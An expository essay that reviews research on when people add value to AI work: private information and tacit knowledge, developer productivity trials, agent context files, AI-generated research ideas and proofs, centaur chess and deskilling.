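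AI can learn some things that people know but can't put into words. Another of Polanyi's examples was recognizing a face among thousands, which software now does well after training on labelled photographs, without anyone having to explain how people do it. In practice, whether AI can learn a piece of tacit knowledge depends on whether enough examples have been recorded. The shop may have thousands of old complaints and know which of those customers left, so an AI could learn to predict which complaining customers will leave. But a packer who can feel that a box is too weak leaves no such record for an AI to learn from.

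### House prices with and without photographs

*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested the value of information that people have and an AI lacks. Participants estimated the prices of 15 houses with help from an AI that had learned to predict prices from the street, city, size and number of bedrooms and bathrooms. Everyone saw these details, but only a randomly chosen group also saw a photograph of each house. Participants made their own estimate, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one. The analysis covered 101 people, 48 of them with photographs.

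| Average error | Without photographs | With photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Team | $160,095 | $148,009 |

The team with photographs achieved synergy. The team without photographs had a small lead over the AI that could easily have been due to chance. Because the researchers assigned the photographs at random, the result is good evidence that private information caused the improvement.

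Photographs reduced the average error of people working alone by about $51,000 but that of the teams by only about $12,000, because the AI's estimate had already made up for much of what people without photographs got wrong. People also used their information imperfectly. With photographs, always choosing the better of the person's first estimate and the AI's would have given an average error of about $101,000. Participants reduced the error by about $27,900 per house by moving the AI's estimate towards their own when theirs was better, but they added back about $12,800 on balance in other cases, mostly by changing the AI's estimate for the worse when it was better than theirs.

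The AI lacked the photographs only because the researchers withheld them. Many current models can examine images, so a company with photographs of its houses should give them to the AI before hiring someone to look at them. The experiment is a better guide to cases where the person has seen something that no one photographed, such as damp in the cellar.

### Testing whether experts know something extra

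Outside an experiment, nobody knows in advance what the experts have noticed. Comparing their accuracy with the AI's doesn't show whether they have useful information the AI lacks, because an expert can have such information and still do worse overall by handling the rest of the case badly. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that avoids this problem.

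One study looked at 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. Hospitals also use a standard risk score, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts such as blood pressure, pulse and a history of heart failure. The score doesn't include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. That information may not be in the patient's records, but a doctor can ask the patient about it.

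The test starts by pairing patients who are identical on all nine facts. Suppose a doctor admitted one patient in a pair and sent the other home, and only one of them turned out to need hospital care. If the doctors knew nothing beyond the nine facts, they would be as likely to have admitted the wrong one as the right one. Swapping the two decisions would then improve the results about as often as it made them worse. In symbols, the test looks for evidence against

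$$Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X$$

*X* is the nine facts, *Ŷ* is the doctor's decision and *Y* is whether the patient needed care. The formula means that once we know the nine facts, knowing the doctor's decision doesn't help us predict whether the patient needed care.

Among 1,000 pairs of patients with the same nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair changed the number of mistakes in 44 pairs. The swap made the results worse in 42 of those and better in two, whereas guessing would have given about 22 of each. The doctors must have known something that the nine facts left out.

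Yet relying on the score alone would arguably have led to better decisions. Doctors admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% needed it, and 55% of their decisions were right. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the patients who needed care, compared with the doctors' 99%. A hospital that replaced the doctors with the score would make fewer mistakes overall but lose whatever the doctors learned from talking to patients.

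The result applies to any algorithm limited to those nine facts, but not to an AI that also reads the doctor's notes or asks the patient about blood thinners. The test also doesn't show what the doctors knew or how to combine that knowledge with the score. Alur and colleagues point out that it doesn't account for the possibility that an expert's decision changes the outcome, as when hospital treatment prevents a crisis.

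### What judges see in the courtroom

Private information can also make decisions worse. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) examined 758,027 bail decisions in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The law there required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court when deciding on release before trial. The judges saw the defendant and heard the lawyers, while the researchers' algorithm had only the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record.

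Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come to court, so the judges' decisions are hard to score. The researchers relied on two facts to get around this: cases reached judges more or less at random, and some judges released more people than others. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had the algorithm choose which of them to jail, until the overall jailing rate matched a stricter judge's. They could then compare the algorithm's choices with the stricter judge's.

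By one estimate, using an algorithm to decide which defendants to release before trial could cut missed court appearances by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed appearances. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest.

This gap could have arisen because the judges misread the written record, rather than because the courtroom misled them. To separate the two, the researchers trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions from that record. It copied the judges' habits, including their bad ones, but left out anything particular to one hearing. If the judges had learned something useful in court, they should have done better than this imitation, but they did worse. On average, whatever made judges depart from their usual practice added more error than information.

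A defendant's appearance or manner may have swayed the judge, but so may the judge's own mood, and the study can't separate the two. Judges may also have cared about things the algorithm ignored, such as whether the defendant had children at home.

Individual judges also differ from the average. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's bail recommendations. About 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and the other 10% did better. The more successful judges seemed to use more relevant private information and react less strongly to striking events.

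The bail and emergency studies are compatible because they tested different things. Alur and colleagues asked whether experts' decisions contain any extra information, while Kleinberg and colleagues asked whether experts' departures from their usual practice help on balance. An expert can know something useful but lose the benefit by also reacting to things that don't matter, as the observer did with the broken legs. The kind of information may matter too, since a patient's answer about blood thinners is much more like a broken leg than a defendant's manner is.

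### Developers who know their project well

These studies concern single decisions, but software developers build up context over years. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested AI with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The researchers work at METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do.

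The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI on each. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the delay and found evidence for five. Two of these were that the developers knew their projects too well to need much help, and that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. Developers described having information that the AI didn't have, such as which data the code would handle or which odd old cases it still had to support. These two causes are hard to tell apart, since a developer with five years' experience both works quickly and knows things that nobody wrote down. The trial didn't vary how much information the AI had about each project, so it can't show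 how much of the delay came from missing context.

The first trial used AI tools from early 2025, and the slowdown it found has probably gone. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks by 57 developers. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

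METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the real gains are probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants left out some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to count.

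Even a reliable speedup wouldn't show that the agents had acquired the missing project knowledge, because the models had improved in other ways and the developers had more practice using them.

### Context files

The most direct way to supply project knowledge is to write it in a file, often named AGENTS.md, that the agent reads before it starts work. The developer's 800 lines of "organizational scar tissue", mentioned earlier, are one such file.

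Tests of such files have had mixed results. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, gave several coding agents the same tasks with and without the files. Files written by a project's developers raised the agents' success by about 4% on average, while files written by a language model lowered it by about 3%. Both kinds made the work roughly 20% more expensive. The agents generally followed the instructions in the files, such as running more tests and reading more of the code, and unnecessary instructions made the tasks harder.

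Lulla, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) measured speed in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents*. On 124 pull requests from ten projects, agents with a context file took about 29% less time at the median and produced about 17% less text than those without one, while completing tasks at similar rates. The two studies used different agents and tasks, which may be why one found extra cost and the other a saving.

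Gloaguen and colleagues also found that context files written by a language model became helpful once the rest of the projects' documentation was removed. This suggests that a context file helps when it contains something the agent can't easily find elsewhere. A model that summarizes the shop's code can list the programs that handle orders, but it can't add the hours when the warehouse prints its packing lists. Someone at the shop has to add those hours, and that one line may help the agent more than pages of description.

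Evaluations of this sort probably understate how much such a line helps, because they score an agent by whether its code passes automatic tests, which cover only the requirements that somebody wrote into them. An agent's code could pass every test at the shop and still cancel an order after the warehouse had printed the packing list.

### Longer inputs and memory

Agents can now find much of a project's written history without help. They can search old discussions, read the notes attached to past changes and look through many files before they edit one. Several leading models accept about a million tokens at once. If a line of code takes ten tokens, that is enough for 100,000 lines, or about a tenth of the average project in METR's first trial. When a project is too large to fit, the agent still has to work out what to look for.

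Many agents can also save notes from one session and read them in the next, so a developer who explains the warehouse's printing hours once may not have to repeat it. But a note can go out of date. If the warehouse moves its printing from four o'clock to noon and nobody tells the agent, the agent will keep accepting cancellations for parcels that are about to leave. A colleague who eats lunch with the packers would probably hear about the change.

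Longer inputs and memory have therefore narrowed the gap most for project history and for rules that someone has stated at least once, but they don't help with facts that never reached a computer. An agent could learn some of those facts by asking, as the doctor asks about blood thinners, but only if it suspected there was something to ask about.

The more of their knowledge people pass on to the AI, the less they can add when they check its answer. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this mathematically for a person who uses an AI's advice imperfectly. Synergy, where the two do better together than either would alone, requires an AI that is good enough to improve the person's answers but not so good that the person's mistakes in using it outweigh what the person adds. When the person's and the AI's information overlaps by less than half, there is only an upper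 limit on how good the AI can be. As the overlap grows, that limit falls and a lower limit appears and rises, until no AI can meet both.

Losing synergy is no reason to keep information from an AI. If a shop writes down its printing hours, its agent may do so well alone that human help no longer improves the result, but customers will still get better service.

### Knowing what to tell the AI

People often fail to share what only they know, even with each other. In experiments that began with the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus in 1985, each member of a group received some facts that everyone had and a few that no one else had. The groups tended to discuss the common facts and neglect the others. *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (2022) explains that people assume others already know what they know. It suggests that an AI could work out which member holds a fact that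 the others lack and encourage that person to share it.

People can easily make the same mistake with an agent. A developer who has known the warehouse's hours for years may not notice that the request makes no sense without them. If so, people who are good at imagining what someone else knows should get more out of AI.

Riedl and Weidmann (2025) found some support for this in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*. They analysed data from 667 people who answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, both alone and in conversation with an AI. They used a statistical model to separate how hard each question was, how well each person did alone and how well they did with the AI. GPT-4o raised people's scores by 29 percentage points, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B raised them by 23.

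The ability to work with AI was separate from the ability to solve problems alone. Riedl and Weidmann also rated how much each person's messages took account of what information the AI had or needed, which psychologists call perspective-taking or theory of mind. People who did this more got better results with the AI, but not on their own. The same person also tended to get better replies when their messages did this more than usual.

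Comparing each person with themselves rules out fixed traits such as intelligence or education as the whole explanation. But people may write fuller messages when they understand a question better, and that understanding could be what improves the replies. No one was randomly assigned to take the AI's perspective.

The questions were also self-contained, so participants had no private facts, such as a broken leg, to give the AI. Their messages could still help by explaining what they were stuck on. A more direct test would give each person a fact that the AI needs, train a random half of them to consider what information the AI lacks, and compare how many in each half mention the fact.

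## Are people still needed to link ideas across fields?

AI systems have found links between ideas that specialists had missed for decades, so people are no longer needed to find every such link. People may still help choose which possible links to test when each test is expensive, and they may help when a group needs varied ideas.

The claim that people are better at linking ideas can mean that they know more fields, notice more useful connections, or judge better which connections matter. The developer at the online shop who suggested holding orders back had to know that email programs hold messages back, notice that this could also solve the warehouse's problem, and judge whether the idea was worth trying. That judgment depended on facts about the shop, such as the courier's charge for late collection. An AI could be better than the developer at noticing the connection but worse at judging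 whether it was worth trying.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

The information scientist Don Swanson described the best-known example in *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986). In Raynaud's disease, cold narrows the blood vessels in the fingers and toes so much that the skin turns white. One set of papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, makes platelets less likely to clump and relaxes blood vessels. Another reported that people with Raynaud's tend to have thick blood, platelets that clump easily and vessels that narrow too readily. Swanson found no paper that connected these findings, and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

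His reasoning can be turned into a method:

1. Choose a disease and collect the papers about it.
2. List the changes in the body that those papers mention.
3. Search other papers for substances that affect these changes.
4. Remove any substance that someone has already studied for the disease.
5. Decide which of the remaining substances to test.

Software can do most of the searching. Swanson and Neil Smalheiser later built a program called Arrowsmith, which listed the terms that two sets of papers had in common and left a person to judge them. Judging is hard because the search produces so many candidates. If the papers on a disease mention 20 changes and 50 different substances affect each one, there are 1,000 candidates. Most will be useless, because the effect is too weak or the substance also does something harmful.

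Only an experiment can show whether a link holds. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a trial in which 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil. Fish oil helped patients tolerate cold if they had the primary form of the condition, which has no known underlying disease, but not if they had the secondary form. So Swanson's link held for some patients.

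All the facts Swanson used were public. Nobody had put them together because the people who read about fish oil didn't read about Raynaud's. Training a language model on both sets of papers removes that obstacle, but the model still has to make the connection.

### Unusual combinations in successful papers

Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, examined whether such combinations are common in influential research. They took 17.9 million papers and looked at which journals appeared together in each reference list. They then compared how often each pair of journals appeared with how often it would appear if citations were shuffled at random:

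$$z = \frac{\text{observed count} - \text{expected count}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

A positive score means the pair is conventional, and a negative score means it is unusual. In 1980, for example, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 when paired with *Experientia* but -17.67 when paired with *Life Sciences*.

Uzzi and colleagues described each paper by its median score, which shows how conventional its typical pair is, and by its 10th-percentile score, which shows whether it contains some unusual pairs. They called a paper a hit if it was among the 5% most cited after eight years. The table shows how many papers from 1990 to 2000 became hits:

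| | Some unusual pairs | No unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical pair very conventional | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Typical pair less conventional | 5.33% | 2.05% |

The most successful papers were mostly conventional but included a few unusual combinations. Only 6.7% of papers did this. Papers with three or more authors contained unusual combinations more often than single-author papers (49.7% compared with 36.1%), perhaps because larger teams cover more specialties.

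These are correlations, and citations measure how much attention a paper gets, not whether it is right. Neither a researcher nor an AI could get the same benefit by adding a random reference from another field. The study supports the value of linking ideas across fields, but it doesn't show that a person has to make the link.

### Knowing more and noticing more

People probably don't know more fields than AI does, because language models learn from text on nearly every academic subject, far more than anyone could read. People have private information about their own field, such as which unpublished experiments failed, but it doesn't give them a wider view of other fields.

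Knowing many fields doesn't guarantee noticing how they connect. The best evidence that AI can do this comes from a geometry problem. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He expected the number to grow only slightly faster than *n*. In 2026 an AI found an arrangement with more pairs than he thought possible. *A milestone in AI mathematics* (Burrows), a satirical newsletter, lists the AI's tools, which come from an advanced part of number theory. *AI löste svårt problem* (8 Sidor, 2026), apparently about the same result, reports that the AI's approach was completely different from anything people had tried.

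Erdős had already connected the two subjects by placing his points on a square grid and using number theory to count the pairs. The AI used much deeper number theory, which specialists in either subject could have done at any time in the intervening decades.

AI has also supplied the main ideas for a famous problem in computer science. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of connections that joins every point in a network, such as the least cable needed to link a company's offices. For a network with *m* possible connections, an algorithm published in 1995 finds the tree in time proportional to *m* on average, but it relies on random choices. The best algorithm without random choices was very slightly slower, and for decades nobody found one as fast.

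Khanna, Putterman and Song closed the problem in November with *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's 6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes their account in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

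AI had a smaller part in a July paper on a related problem. *Tight Bounds for $(1+\epsilon)$-Approximation for Minimum Spanning Trees in Doubling Metrics* (2026) credits ChatGPT with sharpening the analysis of one algorithm's running time and helping to develop the proofs of two other theorems. The November paper refutes the claim that a person must always have the main idea, though two papers can't establish a trend.

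It is weaker evidence about links between fields, because the AI would get the same credit for an idea from within the study of algorithms. It also provides little evidence about judging which connections matter, because computer scientists already knew the problem was important and a proof shows whether an idea works. Swanson had neither advantage when he proposed fish oil.

### Judging ideas before and after testing them

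In 2024 experts preferred an AI's research ideas to those of other experts, but the preference disappeared when the ideas were tested. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited more than 100 researchers who study language and AI. Some wrote research ideas, and others rated these ideas and an AI's without knowing which were the AI's. The raters judged the AI's ideas to be more novel but slightly less feasible.

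Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 experts carry out randomly assigned ideas, 19 from people and 24 from the AI. The experts could change details of the experiments but not the central method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper on the results, which other experts rated without knowing where the idea came from. Ratings ran from 1 to 10:

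| | People's ideas, before | AI's ideas, before | People's ideas, after | AI's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for people's ideas on all four measures, erasing the AI's early advantage. People's ideas finished ahead, but with only 43 projects, that lead could be due to chance.

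One reason is that the first reviewers had to guess whether an idea would work, and some assumed it would. Suppose one idea is worth 9 points if it works and has a 20% chance of working, while another is worth 6 points and has a 50% chance. A reviewer who assumes both will work prefers the first, even though it is worth 1.8 points on average and the second is worth 3.

Finished experiments also revealed problems that reviewers had rarely considered, such as heavy computing requirements and missing comparisons with other methods. A few of the AI's plans were impractical. One proposed having native speakers and cultural experts judge a model's answers, which had excited a reviewer. The person who carried it out used an AI judge instead, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human judgment. Human evaluations were replaced in this way for six of the AI's ideas and none of people's. But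 even when Si and colleagues left those six out, the scores of the AI's ideas fell significantly more than those of people's ideas.

The results also show that even experts have trouble judging which ideas matter before anyone tests them. The reviewers' early ratings were mostly only weakly related to the later ones, and the AI ideas they had found most exciting tended to be less exciting once someone had carried them out. The people who wrote the human ideas may have judged better than the reviewers, since their ideas held up well and their experiments were easier to carry out.

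These experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and covered only ideas about prompting language models. The gap may have narrowed since. In TasteVal, described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than experts, though it could learn from each result and didn't choose the problem. Nobody seems to have repeated the 43-project experiment with 2026 models. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) still treats two of that experiment's follow-up questions as open: how to predict an idea's results without carrying it out, and how to use results to improve later ideas.

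AI systems may have their own weaknesses as judges. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI reviewers of papers focus too much on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than expert reviewers do. Such a reviewer could reject an unusual link between fields because its first version has a flaw.

The value of good judgment depends on the cost of a test. Suppose one in 50 proposed links works, and a good judge can pick a set in which one in 25 does. The judge saves 25 tests for each success. That is worth $500 if an agent can run each test for $20, and $12.5 million if each test is a clinical trial that costs $500,000. A good judge, whether a person or an AI, therefore matters less when tests are cheap. Good judges remain valuable in medicine, but a hospital would have to check its experts' past predictions to find out whether they are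 good judges.

### Cases where people supplied the link

A recent proof about quantum computers depended on a link that people had made years earlier. In 2008 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that quantum computers can't be exponentially faster than ordinary ones on random data, if speed is measured by how many times a program looks at its data. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* explains how they turned this into a statement about polynomials, which are sums of terms such as $x_1x_2$ and $3x_3$. The statement is that if the value of a simple polynomial varies enough, at least one of its variables must have a large influence on it.

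The two questions are connected because a polynomial gives the chance that a quantum program answers "yes", and that polynomial is simple if the program reads its data only a few times. If such a polynomial always has a variable with a large influence, an ordinary program can look up that variable first, then the next most influential one, and soon predict the quantum program's answer on most inputs.

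In November 2026, Physical Superintelligence announced that its research system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, had proved the conjecture. The system had a complete proof on its third day, according to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026). David Turturean, who built the system, gave it the problem and checked the results. The proof builds on earlier work by several mathematicians. The AI's key new step was an inequality, which it derived by using determinants, a tool from linear algebra, to pair inputs.

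People linked quantum computing to polynomials, and the AI found how to prove the statement about polynomials. But no AI in 2008 could have made that link, so the case doesn't show that today's AI would have needed Aaronson and Ambainis to make it.

People can also steer an AI away from mistakes. In a September 2025 passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Aaronson describes telling GPT-5 how he knew its answer was wrong and getting a better one after a few rounds. He thought then that GPT-5 almost certainly couldn't write a whole good paper by itself, but that it could help an expert who was stuck.

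Physicists contributed differently to a result about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together, by judging which problem was worth trying. They wanted a general formula for an interaction that most physicists had assumed couldn't happen. They had worked out the cases with up to six gluons by hand but couldn't simplify the results, according to NDTV's *ChatGPT Spends 12 Hours Reasoning To Derive New Physics Formula*. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) recounts that GPT-5.2 Pro proposed the formula and an internal OpenAI model proved it in 12 hours. Andrew Strominger, one of the physicists, had carefully chosen a problem that a joint effort had failed to solve but that was clear enough to give to an AI.

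These accounts are a biased sample of how people and AI work together. Two of the gluon paper's five authors worked for OpenAI, and Physical Superintelligence announced its own system's success. Companies have little reason to publicize the problems their AI failed to solve. Khanna, Putterman and Song gave up credit they could have claimed, which makes their account more convincing than a company's.

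A single success also doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. Strominger said the physicists might have found a clever trick the next day, or might never have solved the problem. To find out, researchers would have to give the same problems to people alone, AI alone and teams, and record where each idea came from and how many attempts failed.

### Whether AI makes ideas more alike

AI can improve each person's ideas while making a group's ideas more alike, as Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024). About 300 people wrote very short stories, and some of them, chosen at random, could request ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated stories by writers who could get up to five ideas as about 8% more novel than stories by writers who had no AI. But stories written with AI ideas were more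 alike than stories written without them.

Other experiments found a similar pattern. *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reanalysed data from people who invented a toy using a brick and a fan. Nine of those who used ChatGPT independently chose the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The Boston Consulting Group consultants described earlier produced better but less varied ideas for shoes when they used GPT-4.

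Asking one model for more ideas may not help much. In a 2024 experiment, Si and colleagues had a model generate 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, but only about 200 were left after they removed near-duplicates.

Suppose ten people at the online shop each propose a way to reduce late deliveries, and each proposal has a 10% chance of working. If the proposals are all different and succeed independently, the chance that at least one works is

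$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

Now suppose that AI raises each proposal's chance to 15%, but the ten people end up with only three different proposals. The chance that at least one works is then

$$1 - 0.85^{3} \approx 39\%$$

Each person has a better proposal, but the shop is less likely to solve its problem. With AI's help, the group would need at least seven different proposals to do as well as before. Having too few different proposals matters only if the shop can test several. If it can test just one, it should prefer a proposal with a 15% chance of working.

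People's ideas can therefore be useful even when they are worse than the AI's. If the shop adds to the AI's three proposals four different ones from people, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works rises from 39% to about 60%. Similarly, if every laboratory asks the same model for an unusual combination and gets the same answer, they will all test the same idea.

But the variety could come from the AI instead. The shop could use models from different companies, or give one agent the customers' complaints and another the courier's records. To find out whether its staff still add variety, it could have them write their proposals before seeing any from the AI, then count the good ones that no model suggested.

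## Which roles should people keep as AI gets better at them?

People have reasons to keep choosing the aims of important work and answering for its results, even if an AI could do either better. Most other roles are worth keeping only while people improve the result or need the practice in case the AI fails. People have played chess alongside computers for decades, and the recorded results show what can happen to human roles as machines improve.

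### Human-computer chess

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, at chess in 1997. For some years afterwards, many players thought a person working with a chess engine (a program that evaluates positions and chooses moves) was stronger than either alone. Players call such a team a centaur, and call tournaments that allow any outside help freestyle chess.

Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won a major online freestyle tournament in 2005 against teams that included grandmasters. They were rated 1685 and 1381, as ordinary club players are. According to their own account in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), they usually picked up to three candidate moves, from experience or from what several engines agreed on, then divided up the analysis and compared the engines' evaluations. In one game against a grandmaster,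 nearly every engine preferred a pawn move, but they moved their queen instead and won. Stephen had tested that game's opening in hundreds of engine games. Their account contradicts Jakob Nielsen's claim in *When Humans Add Negative Value* (2025) that they always played the engine's move without any analysis of their own.

It is less clear that freestyle teams in general outplayed the engines of the time. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later engine to judge 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 and about as many by engines alone. Of the 100 performances that best matched the later engine's choices, 85 came from freestyle teams. But the freestyle teams' errors were, on average, slightly larger than the engines'.

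By 2014 the centaurs' lead was small. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, reported 96 games between centaurs and engines playing alone, from the first 18 rounds of a 29-round tournament. His figures give these results for the centaurs:

| Centaur's colour | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 20 | 30 | 4 | 64.8% |
| Black | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44.0% |

The centaurs had White more often, which is an advantage because White moves first. With the two colours weighted equally, the centaurs scored about 54%. This lead could be chance, since they won only 24 of the 37 games that weren't drawn. Nickel thought they gained from comparing engines that disagreed and from choosing openings well, but lost time and made operating mistakes. One centaur missed a winning attack because he trusted the engines that rated it a draw.

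After a similar event in 2017, a player posting as Ozymandias in *$20,000 ICUC* called the gap between the best centaurs and the best engines "negligible". Another player warned that mouse slips and lost connections would soon decide more games than the engines did. A third disagreed, saying he still won games by choosing the engine move he sensed would lead to an attack.

Correspondence chess players may use engines, but they may also take days over a move, which gives them more time to contribute. Even so, players drew 87% of the games in the 28th world championship final, according to The Washington Times (2016). Jon Edwards won the 32nd with only two wins, and he writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that one of them came from a clerical error. The 33rd, which ended in August 2025, had 126 draws and ten wins, all ten because one of the 17 players had died (Tani,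 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). The ten winners of those games shared the title.

The human players in the centaur teams may have understood things the engines missed, even though these games were drawn. If chess is a draw when both sides play well, a good enough engine can always draw, no matter how much its opponent knows.

In chess, the human role also changed before it shrank. According to *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, traditional chess skill predicted results less well once players had strong engines, while skill at selecting and tuning the engines began to matter. The review also notes that overruling a much stronger engine is risky, as the break-even rule predicts.

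### How far chess resembles other work

The goal of a chess game is fixed, so nobody has to decide what counts as winning. Both players can see the whole board, so a person has no relevant facts to add, such as a broken leg or a customer's remark on the phone that a parcel is a present. An engine can play millions of practice games and learn the result of each one immediately.

Some ordinary work is much like chess. If an online shop wants the shortest delivery route between 40 known addresses, a driver who redraws the computer's route will probably make it longer. But a driver who knows that a bridge closed an hour ago can correct a route computed without that information. The chess record is therefore a good guide to tasks with a clear score and complete information, but a poor one to tasks where people choose the aim or have facts the AI lacks.

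Nielsen wants to remove people from much more than chess. He separates agency (deciding which task to start) from judgment (deciding how to do it and whether the result is good). He thinks the value of human judgment is falling fast and that in many fields only exceptional people will still improve on an AI's work. In one experiment he cites, doctors scored about 76% on difficult diagnoses with or without ChatGPT, while ChatGPT alone scored over 92%. He adds that a person who takes half an hour to raise accuracy from 95% to 96% may not be worth the cost.

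His case is strong where an employer has measured the AI alone and found that people make its results worse. Keeping people there for reassurance would harm patients or customers. But the doctors in his example worked from written cases, in which someone had already examined the patient and chosen what to record, so their task was more like chess than a consultation is.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended ones. They had agents do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. TasteVal, in which an AI chose experiments more efficiently than experts, doesn't contradict this finding, because researchers had already set the problems. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving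 quickly and plan to repeat their tests with newer models. Their result is a reason to keep people in charge of open-ended research now, but it may not hold for later models. It is also weak evidence about routine work, where Nielsen's advice has a drawback that his accuracy figures don't measure.

### Deskilling

Deskilling means losing an ability because an automated system now exercises it. The best-known evidence from medicine is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The researchers looked at how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, when they worked without the AI. They compared the three months before the AI arrived with the three months after:

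| Period | AI in use | Colonoscopies | With an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), which means doctors found an adenoma in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 examined. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex.

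The study doesn't prove that the AI caused the drop. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, 74% more than in the first, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. The patients may also have differed in ways that nobody recorded, and the study had no comparison group of centres without AI over the same months. The last row of the table adds to this doubt, because doctors using the AI also found fewer adenomas than the same centres had found before it arrived, although the AI should have helped them. Either the doctors' skills declined by more than the AI could make up for, or something else made detection harder for everyone.

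Three months is also a short time for doctors to lose a skill built up over 2,000 examinations. They might instead have got used to waiting for the AI to mark something, and looked less carefully when it was off. That habit could be easier to reverse than a lost skill, though it would be no better for the patients examined without the AI.

In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that different parts of a skill fade at different rates. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the plane by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble recognizing instrument failures and keeping track of their position without the map display. An employer who tests only whether staff can still carry out a procedure might therefore miss a decline in the skills that matter most in an emergency.

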